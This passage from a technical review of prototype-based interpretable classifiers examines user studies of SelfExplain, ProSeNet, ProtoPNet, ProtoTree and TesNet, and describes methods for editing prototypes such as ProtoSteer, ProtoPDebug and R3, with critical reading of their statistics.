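Rajagopal and colleagues tested SelfExplain by asking 14 graduate students in computer science to judge explanations for 50 film-review sentences. The students compared it with two post-hoc methods: influence functions, which look for the training examples that most affected a prediction, and saliency, which highlights important words in the input. The researchers shuffled the methods and hid their names. SelfExplain was 32% ahead on adequately justifying the prediction and 29% ahead of the best alternative on being easier to understand. The students also gave it the highest average rating for trust.

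These ratings show what the students preferred, but not whether their trust was justified. SelfExplain's predicted label doesn't depend on the phrases it retrieves, and the students couldn't have known that from reading the phrases. They also saw the correct label next to the predicted one, so the study didn't test whether they could have used the explanation to notice a mistake.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger series of 19 studies on image classifiers, each with 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. In one part, they asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to a model with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

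Those margins are larger than most of the accuracy losses researchers have measured when adding prototypes to an encoder. But people may overestimate how much an explanation helps them. Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 after the task, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. When they learned how well they had done, they lowered the rating to 3.5.

### Do people see the same likeness?

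Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet's matches with 70 questions on Mechanical Turk. For each question, people read a restaurant review and three prototypes, then chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "None of the above". One was the prototype that ProSeNet had scored highest for that review, and the other two were picked at random from the rest of the model's 80 effective prototypes. After removing careless responses, the researchers had an average of 12.5 valid answers per question, and they treated the most popular answer as correct.

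ProSeNet's choice matched the participants' most popular answer 61.8% of the time. Individual participants matched that answer 66.7% of the time, so the model did nearly as well as a typical person. The comparison slightly favors the model because the score leaves out questions where "None of the above" was the most popular answer, which means people rejected ProSeNet's prototype along with the others.

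ProSeNet could also reach this level of agreement without judging similarity well. Suppose half the prototypes are positive and half negative, and ProSeNet always chooses one with the same sentiment as the review. The chance that neither of the two random prototypes shares that sentiment is 1/4, the chance that exactly one does is 1/2, and the chance that both do is 1/4. If people chose at random among the prototypes with the right sentiment, they would agree with ProSeNet in 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3, or 58%, of cases. The study is therefore better evidence that ProSeNet distinguishes positive from negative reviews than that it finds the most similar prototype.

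For photographs, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair of patches looked. With ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). With ProtoPNet, the researchers compared rankings, so a strong negative correlation would have meant agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, neither significantly different from zero. But the reported p-values match a test on only ten data points, and with so few, a correlation of −0.52 could easily reflect real agreement. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

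Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, had other objections to that design, because people understand fine-grained rating scales differently and ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover more than the network matched. They instead outlined the most strongly activated area of each image and asked Mechanical Turk workers simpler questions. The workers saw two examples at a time and chose the good one, both or neither. The images were of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives.

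The workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant, identifying part of its subject, and separately whether a prototype and its match in a new image showed the same thing:

| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
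| SPARROW, a ProtoPNet with extra terms to keep prototypes coherent | 51.8% | 36.7% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. Judging TesNet by its prototypes alone would therefore make its explanations seem much better than they are. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, so the poor matches didn't come from prototypes that had little influence on it.

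A network can classify well with matches like these because it only needs an image to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of other classes. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The outlines may also explain some of the low scores in the table, since a cell's similarity can depend on pixels far outside the highlighted area, and the study's results don't show whether a given match was strange or just badly outlined.

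### Can people predict or check the model?

The most practical test is whether people do better with an explanation than without it. Rajagopal and colleagues showed three judges 16 film-review sentences and asked them to predict SelfExplain's label, with and without its explanation. The researchers chose equal numbers of the model's right and wrong predictions for each class. This was sensible, because someone who always gave the correct label would match the model on only half of them. With explanations, the judges' predictions improved by an average of 22%.

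If that means percentage points, each judge got three or four more sentences right. The retrieved phrases could have revealed the label without explaining it, since "bravo" suggests a positive label whatever else is in the review. That would help someone predict the model's label, but users can already see the label and more often need to know whether to believe it.

Zhang and colleagues gave example parts for each of SESM's selection heads to three people with no training in reading heart recordings. Their average accuracy rose from 54.3% to 69.1%. With ProSeNet's 30 prototypes, it rose only to 61.0%. The participants started with the heads that most clearly indicated one kind of heartbeat, such as the one that selects the crests of normal beats, and used the more ambiguous heads as supporting evidence.

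This suggests that laypeople can learn something from the parts, but the average covers only three people. The gain of 14.8 points could mean that all three improved by about that much, or that one improved by 44 points and the other two not at all. The paper doesn't report the individual scores or the number of heartbeats. It also doesn't report whether the same people used SESM's parts after ProSeNet's prototypes. If they did, practice could explain some of the difference.

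Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind a prediction, and BagNet is a self-explaining model that adds up evidence from small regions. The researchers used bird photographs and hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations.

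In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column gives results for photographs the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen from four |
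|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best at helping them tell right from wrong: they believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. But that isn't much help in practice. Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. At these rates, a user would accept 59 correct predictions and 11 wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be about 85% accurate instead of 80%, but the user would also reject 21 correct predictions to catch 9 mistakes.

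Grad-CAM was clearly better than ProtoPNet at helping people choose among four species, even though it is post-hoc. But when the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM chose the correct species only 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing. They had apparently learned to identify the model's prediction, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues didn't test the prototype networks on wrong predictions in this task, so their study doesn't show whether ProtoPNet has the same weakness.

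They also simplified the prototype explanations after people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matched patches without the similarity scores and weights. With ProtoTree, they saw the model's earlier decisions and chose among the four species by making the last two decisions themselves. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM.

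Davoodi and colleagues restored some of the missing information and got very different results. They showed people the ten most active prototypes in order, with relative confidence scores and a number for each prototype's class, and asked which class the model had chosen. People were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes.

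The 96% for ProtoPNet doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' 54.5%, because the tasks were very different. The task behind the 96% showed class numbers beside the prototypes, so a participant could find the most common number near the top of the list without looking at the birds. The researchers had also kept only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, this was true of just 12% of decisions. The result shows that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up the evidence in its final step, but not that they can judge the evidence.

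### Evidence from experts

The participants in these studies were mostly online workers and students. A radiologist might notice a meaningless prototype that laypeople would accept, or understand one that looks like noise to them. Elhadri and colleagues write that many consider evaluation by domain experts on real tasks the best way to assess explanations, but that researchers rarely do it because of the cost and effort.

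The gap is most serious in medicine, where the field is growing quickly. Of the 486 studies in *Deep Prototype Learning*, 401 date from 2024 or later. For the heartbeat models, two cardiologists confirmed that ProSeNet's prototypes were meaningful, and SESM was tested with the three laypeople. Neither test measured whether doctors diagnose patients more accurately with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

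### Replacing a prototype by hand

People may be able to improve the model by editing its prototypes, even if they can't reliably check individual predictions. This is easier than correcting most other networks, because a user can delete or replace a readable example instead of adjusting thousands of numbers. ProSeNet lets users create, revise and delete prototypes before further training.

A user's chosen text has to survive this further training. Ordinary training moves a prototype's vector freely and then uses projection to find a text that fits it. For a text that the user has fixed, ProSeNet works in the opposite direction and calculates the vector from the text:

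pᵢ = r(seqᵢ)

Here seqᵢ is the user's text and r is the encoder. Suppose the encoder turns "slow service" into the vector (1.0, 2.0). After a training step changes the encoder, the same text might become (1.1, 1.8), so ProSeNet moves the prototype there. It skips projection, which could replace the text with a different one. The prototype therefore always represents "slow service", while the encoder can still learn which reviews should lie close to it.

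The published procedure keeps the text of a user's prototype fixed during training, but not the prototype's weights in the final layer. If the prototype didn't help the predictions, training could give it weights close to zero, and it would stay on the list with almost no effect on the predictions. A user who wants to know whether an edit mattered has to check the weights as well.

Ming and colleagues tried this procedure after their first round of questions. For each question on which ProSeNet disagreed with the majority, they looked at the prototype it had chosen and the reviews closest to that prototype. If those reviews had mixed sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews were consistent but the prototype was misleading, they replaced it with a better example from those reviews. They replaced 13 prototypes and removed 5. After retraining, accuracy on the test set was 0.1%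 higher.

They then repeated the survey, with an average of 12.3 valid answers per question. ProSeNet's agreement with the majority rose from 61.8% to 68.2%, which the paper calls a significant increase. But that is a difference of only four or five questions out of 70, and each figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. Individual participants also agreed with the majority more often (69.8%, up from 66.7%), so the second set of questions may have been easier. The edits probably helped, since they targeted known failures, but the experiment is too small to establish this. It also doesn't show how well ordinary users would do, because the researchers made the edits themselves.

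### An interface for experts

*ProtoSteer* (2019) presents an interface that lets domain experts, such as mechanics, edit ProSeNet's prototypes without a model developer's help. It lists the prototypes with their weights for each class. A bar beside each prototype shows how many inputs have it as their closest prototype and how many of those the model classifies correctly. Experts can sort the list by accuracy to find the prototypes behind the most errors, or by similarity to put near-duplicates next to each other.

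To find a replacement, the user can search the data for a sequence of words or fault codes. An exact search scores each result by the share of the query it contains in the right order. For the query "slow service", for example, "slow and rude service" gets a full score and "service was slow" gets half. A looser search compares encodings, so it can also find phrases with different words. After retraining, the interface shows which inputs have moved from one prototype to another, and the user can undo the change.

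The researchers tested ProtoSteer through case studies and interviews with experts, using customer reviews and vehicle fault logs. They report that user involvement made the prototypes more concise while accuracy stayed similar. This is good evidence that experts can work with the interface. Only a controlled comparison, such as one with randomly chosen edits, could show how much of the improvement came from the experts' knowledge.

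### Removing misleading clues

Editing can also remove a confound, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task, such as the background behind a bird. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method for doing this. A confound can affect a ProtoPNet's output only if some prototype responds to it, so a person can inspect the prototypes and the images they match most strongly, and flag any prototype that responds to a confound.

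When a user flags a prototype, ProtoPDebug cuts out the confounded patch and adds a term to the training loss that discourages prototypes from responding to it. Deleting the prototype would not be enough, because further training could learn the same clue again. Users can also mark prototypes as valid, and the process repeats for as many rounds as necessary. Clicking on a few prototypes is much faster than outlining the relevant pixels in many training images, since one prototype may respond to the same confound in all of them.

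The method depends on people noticing the confound. Users can easily flag a patch of sky, but they would probably have missed the compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Elhadri and colleagues add that people struggle to judge a prototype that stands for several things at once.

### Learning what people prefer

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to imitate people's judgments of prototypes, which reduced the need for people to inspect each one. Six Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 700 matches between a prototype and a bird photograph from 1 to 5. They based the rating on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and could adjust it by one point depending on how characteristic the body part was.

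The researchers used 500 of these matches to train a reward model, a network that gives each match a score r. It learns from pairs of matches, using a standard formula for preferences:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the probability is 62%. On pairs from the other 200 matches, the reward model predicted which one people had rated higher 90.1% of the time. The researchers left out pairs with nearly equal ratings, which made the task somewhat easier.

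Their method, called R3, then corrects the prototypes in three steps. Reweighting moves each poorly rated prototype to increase this sum over the training images of its class:

Σ r / (100 d² + 1)

Here d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the closest cell of an image, and r is the reward for that match. If two cells are equally far from the prototype and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, moving towards the first raises the sum four times as fast as moving towards the second. Such moves don't help a prototype that lies among background patches, because there is nothing better nearby. Reselection replaces such a prototype with random patches from the same class until one gets a high enough reward. Finally, retraining adjusts the whole network with ProtoPNet's usual loss.

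The table shows accuracy on 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species:

| Encoder | Original ProtoPNet | After reweighting and reselection | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

Changing the prototypes to suit people lowered accuracy by 17 to 27 points at first. The encoder and the final weights were still tuned to the old prototypes, so this fall doesn't show that people prefer useless features. Retraining raised accuracy above its original level with four of the five encoders. The researchers conclude that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict in the long term. That goes a little too far, because the main comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet given the same extra training without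 feedback, so some of the gain of up to 2 points may come from training for longer.

The prototypes did improve by one fairly independent measure. The average score for how well their strongest activations overlapped with the bird rose from 73.2 to 86.8 across all the networks tested. The average reward also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but this is weaker evidence because the method optimised the reward directly. Ratings of the corrected prototypes by new participants would have been more convincing.

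The raters saw one match at a time, so the reward model can't detect a prototype that shows a head in one photograph and a wing in another. Prototypes are also rewarded separately, so several highly rated ones can end up on the same part of the bird, as Li, Netzorg and colleagues found.

### When feedback makes a model worse

A prototype that makes no sense to a person may still be useful. For example, ProtoPNet can use texture or contrast, and a reward model trained on people's ratings might penalise this. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can lower accuracy when a network's features don't match human intuition. Deliberately false feedback can also corrupt a model. For example, someone with access to ProtoPDebug could flag the most useful prototypes as confounds, and training would then suppress them.

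However, test accuracy can fall even when the feedback is right. Elhadri and colleagues show a network that classifies skin lesions and has a prototype for coloured patches, which appear only in images of benign lesions. A dermatologist would be right to remove this prototype, because a coloured patch gives no information about the skin. But accuracy would probably fall on test images from the same collection, because the patches predict the label there too. Accuracy would also fall if the dermatologist instead removed a prototype for a subtle texture that did indicate disease. Testing the edited model on images from another hospital, where the coloured patches don't appear, would help distinguish the two cases.
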